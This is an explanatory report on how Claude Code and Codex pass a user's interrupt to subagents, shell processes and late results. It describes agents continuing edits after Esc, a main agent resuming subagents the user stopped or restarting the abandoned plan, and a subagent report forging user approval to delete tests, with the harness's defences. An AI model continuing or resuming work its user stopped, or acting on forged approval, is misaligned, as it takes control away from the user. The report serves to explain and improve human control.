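# How coding assistants handle a user's interrupt while subagents are running

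## What a user's interrupt can stop when work has been delegated

Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor let a language model read a software project's files, run commands and change the code. For larger jobs, they can start subagents, which are separate model runs that each do part of the work. The user can interrupt at any time by pressing Esc or Ctrl+C, or by clicking a Stop button. The effect is easy to predict with a single agent, but with several it depends on how the program passes the interrupt along. The interrupt may stop all of them, or only the agent the user is talking to, in which case the others' results may still arrive a few minutes later.

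### The agent loop and the turn

A language model only produces text, so a program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's message and the conversation so far. If the model requests a tool call, such as a shell command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle, called the agent loop, ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call, which may be after hundreds of calls.

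From here on, a "turn" is one run of the main agent's loop, from a user's message until the agent stops and waits. This follows Bolin, who counts everything from the user's message to the final reply as one turn. That sense suits this subject better than Anthropic's because an interrupt cuts off the whole run. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* counts each model response as a turn. In its example, a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model runs the test suite and gets three failures, reads the source file and its tests, edits the source file, runs the tests again, and reports that they pass. Anthropic counts four turns there.

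During a turn, the harness is almost always waiting for the model's output, a tool, or the user's permission. If there is only one agent, an interrupt has to end that wait and prevent the next step. Nothing else is running unless a command has left a process behind.

### Foreground and background subagents

A subagent is a second agent loop with its own context (its instructions and its history of messages and tool results). The main agent, which the user talks to, gives it a task through a tool call and later gets a summary back. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that test logs, stack traces and search notes make the model less reliable when they pile up in the main conversation, so it helps to keep them somewhere else. Delegating uses more tokens, the fragments of text by which vendors measure model use, because every subagent does its own model and tool work. OpenAI also advises care with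 subagents that edit code in parallel, since their edits can conflict. Anthropic suggests separate checkouts of the repository for tasks that edit the same files.

The main agent waits for a foreground subagent's result before it continues. A background subagent runs while the main agent does other work or sits idle, and its result arrives later. In Claude Code, the result arrives as a notification in a later turn, according to Anthropic's documentation covering version 2.1.314.

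So the main agent's turn can end with subagents still at work. Under *Prompt lifecycle* in the Agent Client Protocol, an open standard for messages between code editors and agents, an agent must report a session as idle once its foreground work ends, even if background activity continues. The agent may then start new foreground work when a background task finishes, without a message from the user. A session can therefore look finished while two subagents are still using tokens, and a user who presses Esc at that moment has no turn to interrupt.

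### What the stop has to reach

The most immediate thing an interrupt can stop is the model request in progress. OpenAI's API documentation, whose examples use GPT-6 Astra, describes two kinds of request. The harness can cancel an ordinary request by closing the connection. In what OpenAI calls background mode (unrelated to background subagents), the model keeps generating after the connection drops, so the harness has to send a separate cancel call.

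An interrupt may not stop a tool call that is already running. A file read finishes almost instantly, but a call to an outside service is harder to cancel. Assistants often reach such services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Under its revision of 28 July 2026, a server should stop work on a request when the client cancels it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server may ignore the notice if it has no way to cancel that request, and the client should then discard any late response. In the worst case, the user sees the call as cancelled but the database change it requested still goes through. The client cancels a request to a remote server over HTTP by closing the response stream, but it must send an explicit message to a local server connected through standard input and output.

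Each subagent runs its own loop. To the main agent, a foreground subagent is a tool call that has not returned yet, so whatever cancels the call can also reach the subagent. The call that launched a background subagent has already returned, so cancelling the main agent's pending calls does not affect that subagent. The harness has to keep a list of running subagents and signal each one. The same problem recurs one level down if subagents start their own subagents, which Claude Code allows to a depth of three layers by default. Under the Agent Client Protocol's *Cancellation* page, an agent that cancels a request may also cancel the nested activities, but does not have to.

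Shell processes are the last layer, and they can be hard to stop completely. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, provides a function called "kill" that sends a stop signal to a process. According to the documentation for version 26.13.1, on Linux the signal does not end other processes which that process has started. In the documentation's example, a parent process launches a shell, which launches a second program that prints a line every half second. The parent kills the shell after two seconds, but the second program keeps printing. An assistant that runs a test suite or a development server through a shell can likewise create a leftover process, meaning a command or server that keeps running after the agent that started it has stopped. A harness's developers can prevent this by writing code that puts the shell and its descendants into one process group and signals the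 whole group.

The status on screen doesn't reliably show whether an agent has stopped. Node.js marks a process as "killed" once the signal has been sent successfully, even if the process is still running. The Agent Client Protocol's *Prompt Turn* advises editors to mark all of the turn's unfinished tool calls as cancelled when they send the cancel notice. The agent should then stop its model requests and tool calls as soon as possible, but it may still send updates in the meantime. If the stop succeeds, the display is only early by a second or so. If the stop fails at a lower level, the display continues to show the agent as stopped while it is still running. This is called a stale status, as is the opposite error, in which an agent that has ended still shows as running.

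### Cooperative cancellation

Programmers had to stop many parallel tasks long before there were coding agents, and they usually do it with cooperative cancellation. Microsoft's *Cancellation in Managed Threads* describes how this works in .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. The code that starts the tasks creates an object called a cancellation token and passes a copy to each task, which can pass copies to tasks of its own. To stop the work, the original code makes one call, which sets a flag that every copy shares. Each task has to check the flag, at points its programmer has chosen, and then clean up and end, because the call does not force it to stop.

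In Microsoft's sample program, a task loops up to 100,000 times and checks the cancellation flag at the start of each pass. The main program cancels after two and a half seconds, and in the sample output the task detects this in pass 1,430. Each pass takes under two milliseconds, so the delay is too short for anyone to notice. A pass through an agent loop can take much longer, because it may include a minute of model output or a ten-minute test run. If the harness checks the flag only between steps, the user has to wait for the current step to finish. The remedy in .NET is a callback, code that runs as soon as the task is cancelled and interrupts whatever the task is waiting for, such as a web request.

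A task that never received the cancellation token keeps running because it can't detect the cancellation. O'Reilly's *Chapter 10. Cancellation* says that code can be cancelled only if it was written to support cancellation. The programmer's choice of token therefore determines which tasks stop. In Microsoft's *How to* on cancelling a task and its children, the parent passes the same token to every child, and one call signals them all. With linked tokens, cancelling the parent's token also cancels the child's, but the program can cancel a child without stopping the parent. A child with an independent token keeps running when its parent is cancelled.

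An independent cancellation token can be the right choice for a background subagent if the designers want users to be able to redirect the main agent without losing the work in progress. It can also be an oversight. Users see the same behavior in both cases, so it is hard to tell from a complaint that "Esc doesn't stop the subagents" whether the tool has a fault.

### Interrupt and stop by request

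In the strict sense, an interrupt is a stop signal from the user that the program itself carries out. Cooperative cancellation qualifies because ordinary code checks a cancellation flag and responds the same way every time. A message asking an agent to stop is not an interrupt in this sense, because it works only if the model reads the message and acts on it.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes two ways a user can intervene. Pressing Esc cancels the running tool call. A message typed without Esc is queued, and if tool calls are running, the model reads it only after they finish. The model may therefore read "Stop, wrong directory" only after the command has done damage in the wrong directory.

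A stop can also change from one kind to the other as it passes down to a subagent. Vstorm's *Task Cancellation* describes a library for building subagents in Python with two ways for a parent agent to stop them. The hard cancel ends the task at once, with no cleanup or partial results, and may leave things in an inconsistent state. The soft cancel sends the subagent a message, and Vstorm recommends instructions in the subagent's prompt that tell it to stop, save what it has and report. Vstorm calls this cooperative, but it relies on a language model to comply, so in practice it is a stop by request. When it works, the parent gets the partial findings. Vstorm recommends trying the soft cancel first and using the hard one if the task is still running after a reasonable time.

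A user who tells the main agent to "stop all the subagents" also relies on a model to carry out the request. The main agent may call a tool that ends them by force, but it first has to read the message, choose that tool and name every subagent.

### Six questions

What an interrupt does in a given tool, in a given version, comes down to six questions:

1. Are foreground subagents halted?
2. Are background subagents halted?
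3. Are subagents of subagents halted?
4. Do shell processes end?
5. Do late results return and restart the main agent?
6. Can a stopped subagent start again without the user?

A late result is a subagent's output that reaches the main agent after the user has interrupted, and it can set off a new turn. Under the Agent Client Protocol, if a background task finishes and calls for follow-up work while the user is cancelling, that work may begin only after the session has reported the cancellation. But if a request to the user was pending at the time, agents should ignore a late answer to it instead of using it to resume the cancelled work.

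Some harnesses keep a subagent's history after it stops, so a message from another agent can resume it. Who stopped the subagent can matter here. Claude Code, for example, treats a subagent that the user stopped differently from one that the model stopped.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a main agent is rebuilding the login page of a web shop. Subagent A is reading the old code in the foreground, while subagent B edits files and subagent C runs tests in the background. At minute 2, the user sees that the whole plan rests on a misunderstanding and presses Esc. B and C each use 10,000 tokens a minute and would need four more minutes to finish.

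If the tool halts everything, all three subagents stop at minute 2 and use no more tokens. The edits B has already made stay on disk, so one file may be changed while its counterpart is not. C's test command also ends if the stop reaches the shell's child processes.

Under the second policy the tool halts only the main turn. A stops, because the main agent was waiting for it. B and C run on until minute 6:

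2 subagents × 10,000 tokens × 4 minutes = 80,000 tokens

Nobody reads the subagents' reports, so the tokens are wasted. B's edits are harmful because B keeps changing the project for four more minutes, while the user may already be repairing the same files by hand or may have given the main agent a new task that involves them.

The third policy also halts the main turn, but delivers the late results. The subagents use the same 80,000 tokens and make the same edits as before. At minute 6 their reports reach the main agent. Its conversation still contains the original plan, so it may start a new turn and resume the job the user stopped. How much unwanted work it then does depends on how soon the user notices.

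The third policy, which was wasteful in the previous example, does what the user wants in this one. B and C have spent an hour on a task the user wants and need four more minutes. The main agent misreads a side question and starts a long, useless answer, so the user presses Esc to stop that answer. Halting everything would destroy an hour of wanted work. C's test run may produce no results until it finishes, and B would lose what it had worked out about a half-finished change. Redoing the work would take another hour and 1.2 million tokens (2 subagents × 10,000 tokens per minute × 60 minutes).

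The keypress is the same in both stories, so the tool has to guess whether the user wants B and C stopped. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants everything stopped, and *w* the number of tokens B and C have used so far. Letting them continue wastes 80,000 tokens with probability *p*, while halting them wastes *w* tokens with probability 1 − *p*. Halting therefore wastes fewer tokens on average when 80,000 × *p* is greater than *w* × (1 − *p*). At minute 2, *w* is 40,000, so halting is better if *p* is above one third. After an hour, it is better only if *p* is above roughly 94%. This counts only tokens, and including the risk of unwanted edits would lower both thresholds.

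Designers can limit the damage from a wrong guess in two ways. They can add a stop-all command, a separate key or button that ends every running subagent in the session, so that a plain interrupt can leave background work running. They can also keep a stopped subagent's history so that it can resume, and B would then lose minutes instead of an hour. But if the main agent can resume subagents on its own, it may restart one that the user meant to stop for good.

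## What Anthropic documents for Claude Code

Claude Code has a stop-all command and subagents that can resume. Subagents run in the background by default, and pressing Esc ends only the main agent's turn. A user who presses Esc while three subagents are working should therefore expect all three to continue.

That expectation is partly an inference. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* (version of 23 November 2026) explains how to stop a single subagent and what can restart it, but does not cover what Esc does to a running subagent. For a terminal session with default settings, the table shows which answers to the six questions Anthropic states and which only follow from its statements. The newest release is v2.1.337 of 4 December, according to oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.337* (2026), a Japanese news page.

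| Question | What happens | Basis |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1. Foreground subagents | Esc halts them, but the main agent normally has none | Inferred |
| 2. Background subagents | They keep running after Esc | Inferred |
| 3. Subagents of subagents | They keep running after Esc; the effect of stopping their parent is unknown | Inferred |
| 4. Shell processes | Esc stops the command the main agent is waiting for; background commands keep running | First half stated, second half inferred |
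| 5. Late results | They reach the main agent in a later turn | Stated in general, but not for the case after an Esc |
| 6. Restart without the user | A message can restart a subagent that the model stopped, but not one that the user stopped | Stated |

### Subagents start in the background

By default, a subagent that the main agent starts runs in the background. Anthropic's *Changelog* already listed this as the default in v2.1.251. In most interactive sessions, a feature called fork mode also prevents the model from choosing to wait for a subagent whose result it needs.

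A fork is a subagent that begins with a copy of the whole conversation, whereas other subagents begin with a fresh context and a description of their task. Fork mode lets the model start forks on its own. It also makes all subagents run in the background in terminal, VS Code or desktop sessions on the user's machine, so the main agent can't pause until they finish. Anthropic turned fork mode on by default for interactive terminals in v2.1.232 and more widely in v2.1.302. In the invented example, subagent A ran in the foreground and stopped with the main turn. Under today's defaults it would run in the background like B and C, and would keep reading the old login code after the user pressed Esc.

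Users can get foreground subagents back in two ways. The first is to set the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_FORK_SUBAGENT` to 0 and restart, which turns off fork mode. Subagents still start in the background, but the user can then ask the main agent to wait for one, unless that subagent's definition file contains the line `background: true`. The second is to set `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_BACKGROUND_TASKS` to 1, which makes the main agent wait for every subagent. This is less convenient because it also turns off background shell commands, so a development server would block the agent until the command timed out.

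With either setting, Esc should stop subagents, because it cancels the tool call that the main agent is waiting for. Anthropic doesn't present either setting as a way to do this.

The rules differ when there is no interactive screen, and the model can wait for a subagent on its own judgment or when the user asks. This applies to `claude -p`, which runs a single prompt from a script, and to the Agent SDK, Anthropic's library for building programs on top of Claude Code.

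### What remains for Esc

Anthropic's *Interactive mode* (30 May 2026 version) defines Esc as the key that stops the current response or tool call mid-turn and keeps the work done so far. When subagents are running in the background, Esc therefore stops only the main agent's own output and whatever it is waiting for, such as a test run or a web search.

Even that remainder has been shrinking. According to the November version of the same page, a shell command that reaches its time limit moves to the background instead of stopping, unless it starts with `sleep`. Anthropic's release notes (2026) say that since 6 November, calls to outside services in the terminal go to the background immediately if the service runs them as long tasks. oaoage reports that v2.1.337 added a "Run in background" option for running skills (stored instructions for a particular job) in desktop, cloud and remotely controlled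 sessions. These changes let the main agent do other work, but they also increase the amount of work that Esc doesn't stop.

Three observations suggest that Esc does not stop background subagents. First, there is no pending call for Esc to cancel. Second, Anthropic provides a separate key for killing background subagents, which would have little purpose if Esc did the same. Third, Anthropic states that when a background subagent needs permission for a tool call, the prompt appears in the main session, and pressing Esc there denies that one call without stopping the subagent. Claude Code could still signal every subagent on Esc, but it would be odd for Anthropic to build that behavior and never mention it.

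The evidence for foreground subagents points the other way. Anthropic writes that a background command started by a foreground subagent ends when the subagent's run ends, "whether it finished, failed, or was interrupted". So interruption is a normal way for a foreground subagent to end, and Esc is the obvious cause.

A tool call can continue after the user interrupts. On 6 November, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that scripts users attach to the end of a tool call also run on "tool calls that finish after a new message interrupts the turn". These calls take full effect, regardless of what the user saw on the screen.

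The effect of Esc also depends on the context. In the subagent panel, it only moves the cursor back to the prompt. In the optional vim mode, it switches from inserting text to giving commands. Pressing it twice opens a menu for rewinding the conversation or the code to an earlier point, so a user who keeps pressing Esc because subagents are still working can open this menu by mistake if the main agent is idle. Anthropic describes the rewind command as acting on the main conversation, which suggests that subagents would keep running while the user restores old versions of the files those subagents are editing.

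If the user presses Esc while a message is queued, Claude Code ends the turn and sends the message immediately, so the main agent starts working again. This helps when the message is a correction, but not when the user no longer wants to send it. Pressing Up first moves queued messages back into the input box, where Esc leaves them as an unsent draft. Claude Code returns queued shell commands to the input box only if the box is empty and nothing else is queued. Otherwise, they run when the turn ends.

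### Keys that stop or move subagents

To stop one subagent, the user selects its row in the panel below the prompt, or in the list that `/tasks` opens, and presses x. If the subagent has already ended, x only clears the row. If the user has opened the subagent's transcript from the panel, pressing x types the letter x into the prompt.

The panel removes a subagent's row as soon as the subagent finishes successfully, but keeps the row for 30 seconds if the subagent failed or the user stopped it. A row that remains after the user presses x therefore doesn't mean the stop failed. Before v2.1.232, the rows of successful subagents also stayed for 30 seconds.

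Anthropic's key table of May 2026 lists Ctrl+X Ctrl+K as the Claude Code command that kills all running background subagents in the session. Pressing it a second time within three seconds confirms. *Create custom subagents*, which is six months newer, describes the x key but doesn't mention this command. Other sequences that begin with Ctrl+X were still in use in November, so an unannounced removal seems unlikely, but users of a December version may want to test the keys on a disposable subagent before relying on them.

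A stop-all command is useful because many subagents can run at once. Since v2.1.217, Claude Code has by default refused to start another subagent when 20 are already running, but there is no such limit in ultracode, a setting for especially intensive work. At the invented example's rate of 10,000 tokens a minute each, 20 subagents use 200,000 tokens a minute, and stopping them one at a time with x takes a while. If the main agent is still in the middle of a turn, it can start new subagents after the user has killed the old ones, so it makes sense to press Esc before Ctrl+X Ctrl+K.

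Ctrl+B returns the user to the prompt without stopping the work. It moves the shell command or subagent that the main agent is waiting for into the background, where Esc presumably no longer affects it.

Ctrl+Enter sends queued messages without waiting for the running tool calls to finish. Anthropic says its effect depends on what the main agent is doing. If the agent is waiting for shell commands, subagents or other work that can run in the background, Claude Code moves that work there, and the model reads the messages within the same turn. If the model is only writing a response, or is running something that can't be moved, Ctrl+Enter interrupts the turn and Claude Code sends the messages next. It also interrupts the turn if a shell command is ahead of the messages in the queue. Anthropic introduced the shortcut in v2.1.275. Until v2.1.281, it interrupted the turn in every case, which stopped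 work that it now moves to the background.

If a user sends "Stop, wrong directory" with Ctrl+Enter, the message reaches the model almost immediately, but the command keeps running in the wrong directory unless the model ends it. Some terminals treat Ctrl+Enter as Enter, which adds the message to the queue instead. Ctrl+X Ctrl+S does the same job as Ctrl+Enter and works in all terminals.

According to the May 2026 table, Ctrl+C cancels the current input or the model's output; the entry doesn't cover subagents. Ctrl+C also clears a half-written message, which the user can restore with the Up key since v2.1.288. Pressing it twice can quit the program, but on 4 November Anthropic changed some permission dialogs so that a double press goes back or cancels instead.

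### Shell commands

What happens to a shell command depends on which agent started it and whether anything is waiting for it. If the main agent is waiting for the command, Esc stops it. If the main agent started the command in the background, it runs independently of the turn, and the user can stop it from `/tasks`, which lists running shells and subagents.

A background command started by a foreground subagent ends when that subagent does. A background subagent can leave a command running after its own turn ends, and Claude Code notifies it when the command finishes. Since 4 November, background subagents on all providers have moved any shell command still running after three minutes to the background. Anthropic made this change to limit cost, because the provider's stored copy of the subagent's prompt would expire during a long wait. A ten-minute test run therefore runs in the background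 for its last seven minutes. Anthropic doesn't explain what happens to the tests if the user presses `x` to stop the subagent in minute five. Anyone who stops a subagent during a long command can check `/tasks` for a leftover process.

Telling a subagent to stop may similarly leave its current command running. Since 3 November, Claude Code has delivered the main agent's messages to a running background subagent earlier by moving the subagent's current command to the background. According to the release note, this doesn't stop the command. If the message is "stop, the migration is wrong", the subagent may obey promptly while the migration script keeps running.

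Claude Code handles child processes better than the plain `kill` function in Node.js. On macOS and Linux, when the user stops a background task from `/tasks` or Claude Code ends it on exit, Claude Code also stops processes that had detached from the task's shell, such as those started with `setsid` or `timeout`. Anthropic doesn't document this behavior for Windows or for commands cancelled with Esc.

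Otherwise, a background command in a local session has no time limit. Claude Code ends a command that writes more than 5 GB of output. On macOS and Linux, it also stops background tasks when the operating system reports that memory is critically low, but only if the session has been idle for at least half an hour with no turn or subagent running. A forgotten development server normally keeps running until the user stops it or exits.

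### Subagents of subagents

Claude Code allows three layers of subagents by default. Users can change this limit with the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH`, and a value of 1 turns nesting off. Agents in the lowest allowed layer don't get the tool for starting subagents, so they do all their work themselves.

The main agent can't wait for its subagents while fork mode is on, but a subagent waits by default for any it starts. In an interactive terminal, a subagent stays open until it has the results of its subagents, even those running in the background, and only the top-level subagent's summary reaches the main conversation. A reviewer that starts one checker per finding therefore shows as running until the last checker is done.

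This makes it plausible that stopping the reviewer with x also stops the checkers it is waiting for, but Anthropic doesn't confirm this. The user can check the panel, which shows nested subagents as a tree and marks each row with the number of descendants still in the panel, such as "(+4)".

Anthropic documents one arrangement in which a nested subagent can outlive the agent that started it. With `claude -p` or the Agent SDK, and with fork mode off, nested subagents start in the background and their parent doesn't wait for them. If a subagent outlasts its parent, it reports to the main conversation. A program that stops only the parents would probably leave these nested subagents running, and their results would go to a main agent that didn't start them.

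### How a late result comes back

Suppose the user in the invented example pressed Esc at minute 2 and subagent B finishes at minute 6. Claude Code scans B's final report before delivering it. It inserts a backslash into lines that imitate its own system messages or a turn in the conversation, and it puts a warning line above reports that imitate system tags or mention settings for skipping permission checks. The scan doesn't remove or reword any text or judge whether it is malicious. In auto mode, where a classifier approves actions in place of the user, the classifier also reviews the subagent's work and report before delivery.

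The main agent receives the subagent's report in a later turn, inside a completion notification. Anthropic marks the notification as an automated event so that the model doesn't mistake it for a message from the user. If the user asks about progress before the notification arrives, the main agent answers that the subagent is still running.

It is less clear whether the notification starts that later turn by itself or waits for the user's next message. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* (version of 22 November 2026) mentions turns that Claude Code starts on its own, and a finished subagent is an obvious reason to start one. Anthropic describes no exception for results that arrive after the user presses Esc, so Claude Code best fits the third policy from the invented example, in which the tool halts the main turn and still delivers late results.

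If B's report contains the sentence "The user has approved deleting the old tests", the automated label gives the main agent a reason not to rely on it, and any deletion still has to pass the session's permission checks. But even if B's report is accurate, the label doesn't convey that the user has given up on the plan. The user has to tell the main agent so and ask it to stop, after pressing Esc and preferably before the reports come in.

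If a repeated server error or a usage limit ends a background subagent, Claude Code marks it as failed and sends the main agent a message with the error and the subagent's last output. The main agent could then try again if it still has the plan in its context.

### Who can restart a stopped subagent

Claude Code keeps a subagent's full history, including its tool calls and their results, after its run ends. The main agent can message the subagent with the SendMessage tool, and the subagent then resumes in the background where it left off. These histories stay on disk for 30 days by default, and a subagent can resume even after Claude Code restarts if the user reopens the same session.

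The model can stop a subagent with the TaskStop tool. Once that run has exited, the model can resume the subagent by sending it a message, as it could if the subagent had finished normally. If the user stopped the subagent with `x` in `/tasks`, or a program stopped it through the SDK, Claude Code refuses the message and tells the model that the agent has been cancelled.

A user who writes "stop the test subagent" therefore gets a weaker stop than one who presses x. The main agent carries out the written request with TaskStop, but may later message the subagent to resume it if it needs the tests. Background subagents also have SendMessage, so one subagent can resume another. In an interactive session, the resumed subagent then reports to the subagent that resumed it, which waits for the result before finishing. A subagent can also use SendMessage to resume the agent that launched it.

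The user can lift the block on a subagent they stopped. While its row is still in the panel, they can open its transcript and type a message, which restarts it. "After that," the documentation says, a message from the model can resume it again. This most naturally means that the user's restart ends the block. But it could also mean that the block ends when the row disappears, after 30 seconds, which would make it almost useless against a main agent that is still pursuing the plan. Anthropic could remove the ambiguity by replacing the words "After that."

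Anthropic lists only two stops that create the block, pressing `x` in `/tasks` and the SDK request, so subagents killed with Ctrl+X Ctrl+K may still accept messages. Every launch creates a separate instance, so the block doesn't prevent the main agent from starting a new subagent with the same instructions. The user can prevent this in the permission settings by denying the main agent either the tool for starting subagents or one type of subagent by name.

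Two of the built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, can't resume. Explore searches the code, and Plan does research before the main agent presents a plan. Both run once and don't return the ID the model would need to contact them again.

A resumed subagent keeps its old ID, so one that had completed or failed shows as running again. This status is accurate, but a user who saw the subagent end may think it is stale. Resumed subagents count toward the limit of 20, but Claude Code doesn't check the limit before resuming them, so more than 20 can run at once.

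The main agent can restart after something other than the user stops it. Since v2.1.234, when a subscriber's usage limit cuts off a task in an interactive session, Claude Code waits for the limit to reset and then continues automatically, up to three times. Pressing Esc at an empty prompt, or Ctrl+C, cancels the wait, and Claude Code doesn't start another wait for the same reset period. It would be useful if Anthropic were as precise about how long a cancellation lasts for stopped subagents.

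### Programs and background sessions

Programs built on the Agent SDK can stop a subagent by sending a `stop_task` request. Claude Code treats this request like pressing `x` in `/tasks`, so the model can't undo the stop with a message. A company that builds its own interface on the SDK can therefore give users a Stop button with lasting effect. Each request stops one task, so a button that stops everything would have to send one for each running subagent.

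Workflows are a separate feature with their own limits on how many agents can run. As of v2.1.333, the model can end one running agent in a workflow while the others continue, according to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects Anthropic's release notes. Again, it is the model that stops the agent, and the note doesn't mention whether the stopped agent can resume.

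Closing the terminal doesn't reliably stop a session either, because the session can run in the background. When the user presses the left arrow key on an empty prompt, Claude Code can move the session there, along with any queued messages. The main agent reads those messages in the order the user sent them, and background tasks keep running. If the queue holds a command or another item that can't move, the session stays in the foreground and Claude Code shows a notice.

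Exiting, by contrast, ends the session's background shell tasks. Claude Code normally warns the user first if background work is running. A user who thinks they have closed a session may have sent it to the background instead, where its agents can continue to edit files. The command `claude attach <session-id>` brings a running background session back to the terminal. Anthropic added it to the help text in v2.1.251, along with `claude stop` and commands for showing a session's log, restarting it and removing it.

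### The Interrupt hook

Until December 2026, users had no dedicated way to make Claude Code react to an interrupt. Claude Code has long had hooks, which are commands or other handlers that users attach to events. Anthropic's hooks page of 22 November lists a Stop event for when the main agent finishes responding, a SubagentStop event for when a subagent finishes, and an event for turns that end in an API error, but none for turns that the user interrupts.

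v2.1.335 added one, called Interrupt. oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.335* (2026), which cites the release on GitHub, dates it to 3 December. In the release notes as Releasebot reproduces them, the hook fires when a turn is interrupted and reports whether a person, another session or the system stopped it. The same release added similar details to the stop event for mods, which are plugins that run JavaScript inside Claude Code. They can now find out who sent the stop and how it arrived.

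The three categories matter because an interrupt doesn't always come from the keyboard. A script can now record whether a colleague's session stopped the work or something went wrong, so a person who returns to a halted session can find out why it stopped. The release note covers turns and doesn't mention subagents, so it's unclear whether the hook also fires when the user stops a subagent with x.

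A user could combine this hook with an older one, PreToolUse, to check the inference about Esc. Claude Code runs PreToolUse before every tool call, including those of subagents, and passes it the ID of the subagent making the call. The user could set both hooks to write the time to a file, then start a background subagent on a long task and press Esc. If the file shows tool calls from that subagent two minutes after the interrupt, Esc didn't stop it in the version tested.

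The same two hooks could keep subagents from editing files or starting commands after an interrupt. PreToolUse can block a call, so the Interrupt hook could create a marker file, and PreToolUse could deny every subagent call while the file exists. This is a crude form of cooperative cancellation, in which the file is the shared flag and PreToolUse checks it at the start of each tool call. Commands already running would continue, and the subagents' models would keep using tokens until they stopped on their own, so the user would still have to press x to end the subagents.

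## What OpenAI documents for Codex, and what its open code shows

Codex gives each subagent its own conversation, called a thread, and an interrupt appears to stop only the thread that receives it. If a user presses Esc in the main conversation, every subagent will probably keep working, even one whose result the main agent is waiting for. In Claude Code, by contrast, Esc will probably stop a foreground subagent.

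OpenAI's documentation doesn't fully specify how Codex handles an interrupt while subagents are running, but Codex's code is open. The answers below rest mostly on changes that OpenAI's developers made in roughly the first four months of 2026, and on an outside reading of the code from June. Codex had reached v0.170.0 by 18 November, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), so some details may have changed.

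| Question | What happens | Basis |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1. Foreground subagents | They keep running; the interrupt ends only the main agent's wait | Inferred from code |
| 2. Background subagents | They keep running | Inferred from code |
| 3. Subagents of subagents | They keep running after an interrupt; with the older tools, closing their parent closes them too | First half inferred, second half from a test in the code |
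| 4. Shell processes | Background terminals keep running until the user types `/stop` | Stated |
| 5. Late results | They reach the main agent, but it is unclear whether they start a new turn | Inferred from code |
| 6. Restart without the user | Codex doesn't notify the main agent that a subagent was interrupted, but the main agent can probably restart it | First half stated, second half inferred |

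### What users can see and stop

Willison (2026) reports in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* that OpenAI made subagents generally available in Codex on 16 March 2026. In June, Codex started them only when the user explicitly asked. By September, it also started them when a skill or a project's `AGENTS.md` file (standing instructions for agents) called for it, so a user can have subagents running without having asked for any.

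In the terminal, the `/agent` command shows the running threads and lets the user switch between them. In its September documentation, OpenAI tells users to stop a subagent by asking Codex. Neither that version nor the June one covers what Esc or Ctrl+C does to a running subagent.

Other versions of Codex have different controls. In code editors, a panel above the input box can show the running subagents and stop all of them. This panel must be fairly new, because in June OpenAI still described the display of subagents in editors as "coming soon". The web sidebar has read-only lists of running and finished subagents, so users can't stop one there. OpenAI documents no stop-all command for the terminal, while Claude Code has a key combination for this in the terminal.

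### From the key press to the thread

Codex separates the interface, such as the terminal screen, from the core that runs the agents. According to *Overview of Protocol* (2025), which is kept with the code, the interface sends requests through one queue and the core reports events through another. A session runs at most one "task" (called a turn in this report) at a time, and the interface can stop it by sending an `Op::Interrupt` request.

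In the code of *fix: esc in /agent* (commit 2a5bcc053f), Esc sends this interrupt request only if a task is running, the status line is visible and no pop-up menu is open. The fix also stops Esc from interrupting when the typed text begins with `/agent`. Before that, a user who started typing the command to look at a subagent, then pressed Esc to cancel, could stop the main turn by accident. The tests also check that closing the list of agents with Esc doesn't interrupt anything.

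Ctrl+C also sends `Op::Interrupt` if there is work to cancel, as change #14602 shows (*Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop*, commit ba463a9dc7). In that change, OpenAI developer friel-openai also altered what an interrupt does to shell commands. A comment in the code describes a second Ctrl+C shortly after the first as a request to quit. Judging by the name of one test, Codex also moves queued messages back into the input box after an interrupt, ahead of any half-written text.

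The core then aborts the task and reports the abort. Other programs can control Codex through its app server, where the equivalent request is `turn/interrupt`. The server replies with an empty result and later sends a `turn/completed` event with the status "interrupted". Programs should wait for this event before they show the turn as stopped.

Codex also records the interrupt for the model by adding a hidden message to the conversation history that marks the turn as aborted. Before *fix: prevent repeating interrupted turns* (#9043) added this message, the history contained no sign of the interrupt, so the model could resume the abandoned work when the user sent the next message. It might also repeat actions with outside effects, such as reopening a pull request (a proposal to merge code changes).

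As worded in #14602, this message tells the model that the user interrupted "on purpose", that some commands may have partly run, and that it should check the current state before retrying. This gives a main agent in Codex more information after an interrupt than an agent that sees only that its turn ended. But the message covers shell processes and not subagents, so the model has to infer that the subagents' tasks may no longer be wanted. Since v0.128.0, the `agents.interrupt_message` setting has controlled whether Codex records such a message. It is on by default, and turning it off would bring back some of the old risk.

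### How far an interrupt reaches

Codex has the information it would need to stop every subagent at once. *Codex Source Dive (III)*, the outside reading from June 2026, describes a component called AgentControl that all agents in a session share. It keeps a tree of threads, where a subagent might have the address `/root/test_worker` and its child `/root/test_worker/validator`. AgentControl can list these agents, deliver messages between them and interrupt any one of them.

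Some operations apply to a whole branch of the tree. In *core: box multi-agent wrapper futures* (#19059), Bolin mentions a test whose name indicates that closing an agent also closes the agents below it. The same test checks that branches closed explicitly stay closed when Codex reopens the rest. In v0.166.0, released on 29 October, OpenAI also made Codex restore a thread's descendants when the user unarchives the thread.

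An interrupt appears to affect only the thread that receives it. A comment in OpenAI's code defines `Op::Interrupt` as aborting the current task, and each subagent has its own thread with its own task. The main agent has a separate tool for interrupting a child. Nothing in the interrupt code that #14602 changed sends a signal to other threads. OpenAI's developers know how to make an operation cover a whole branch, so this limit is probably deliberate, although they don't justify it in these changes.

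The same reasoning applies to foreground subagents, because in Codex the tool call that starts a subagent returns while the subagent is still working. If the main agent needs the result, it makes a second call that only waits for it. An interrupt cancels the second call, but the subagent doesn't depend on that call.

In the invented example, subagent A would therefore keep reading the old login code after the user pressed Esc at minute 2, and B and C would keep running too. If A also needed four more minutes and used 10,000 tokens a minute, the wasted tokens would rise from 80,000 to 120,000.

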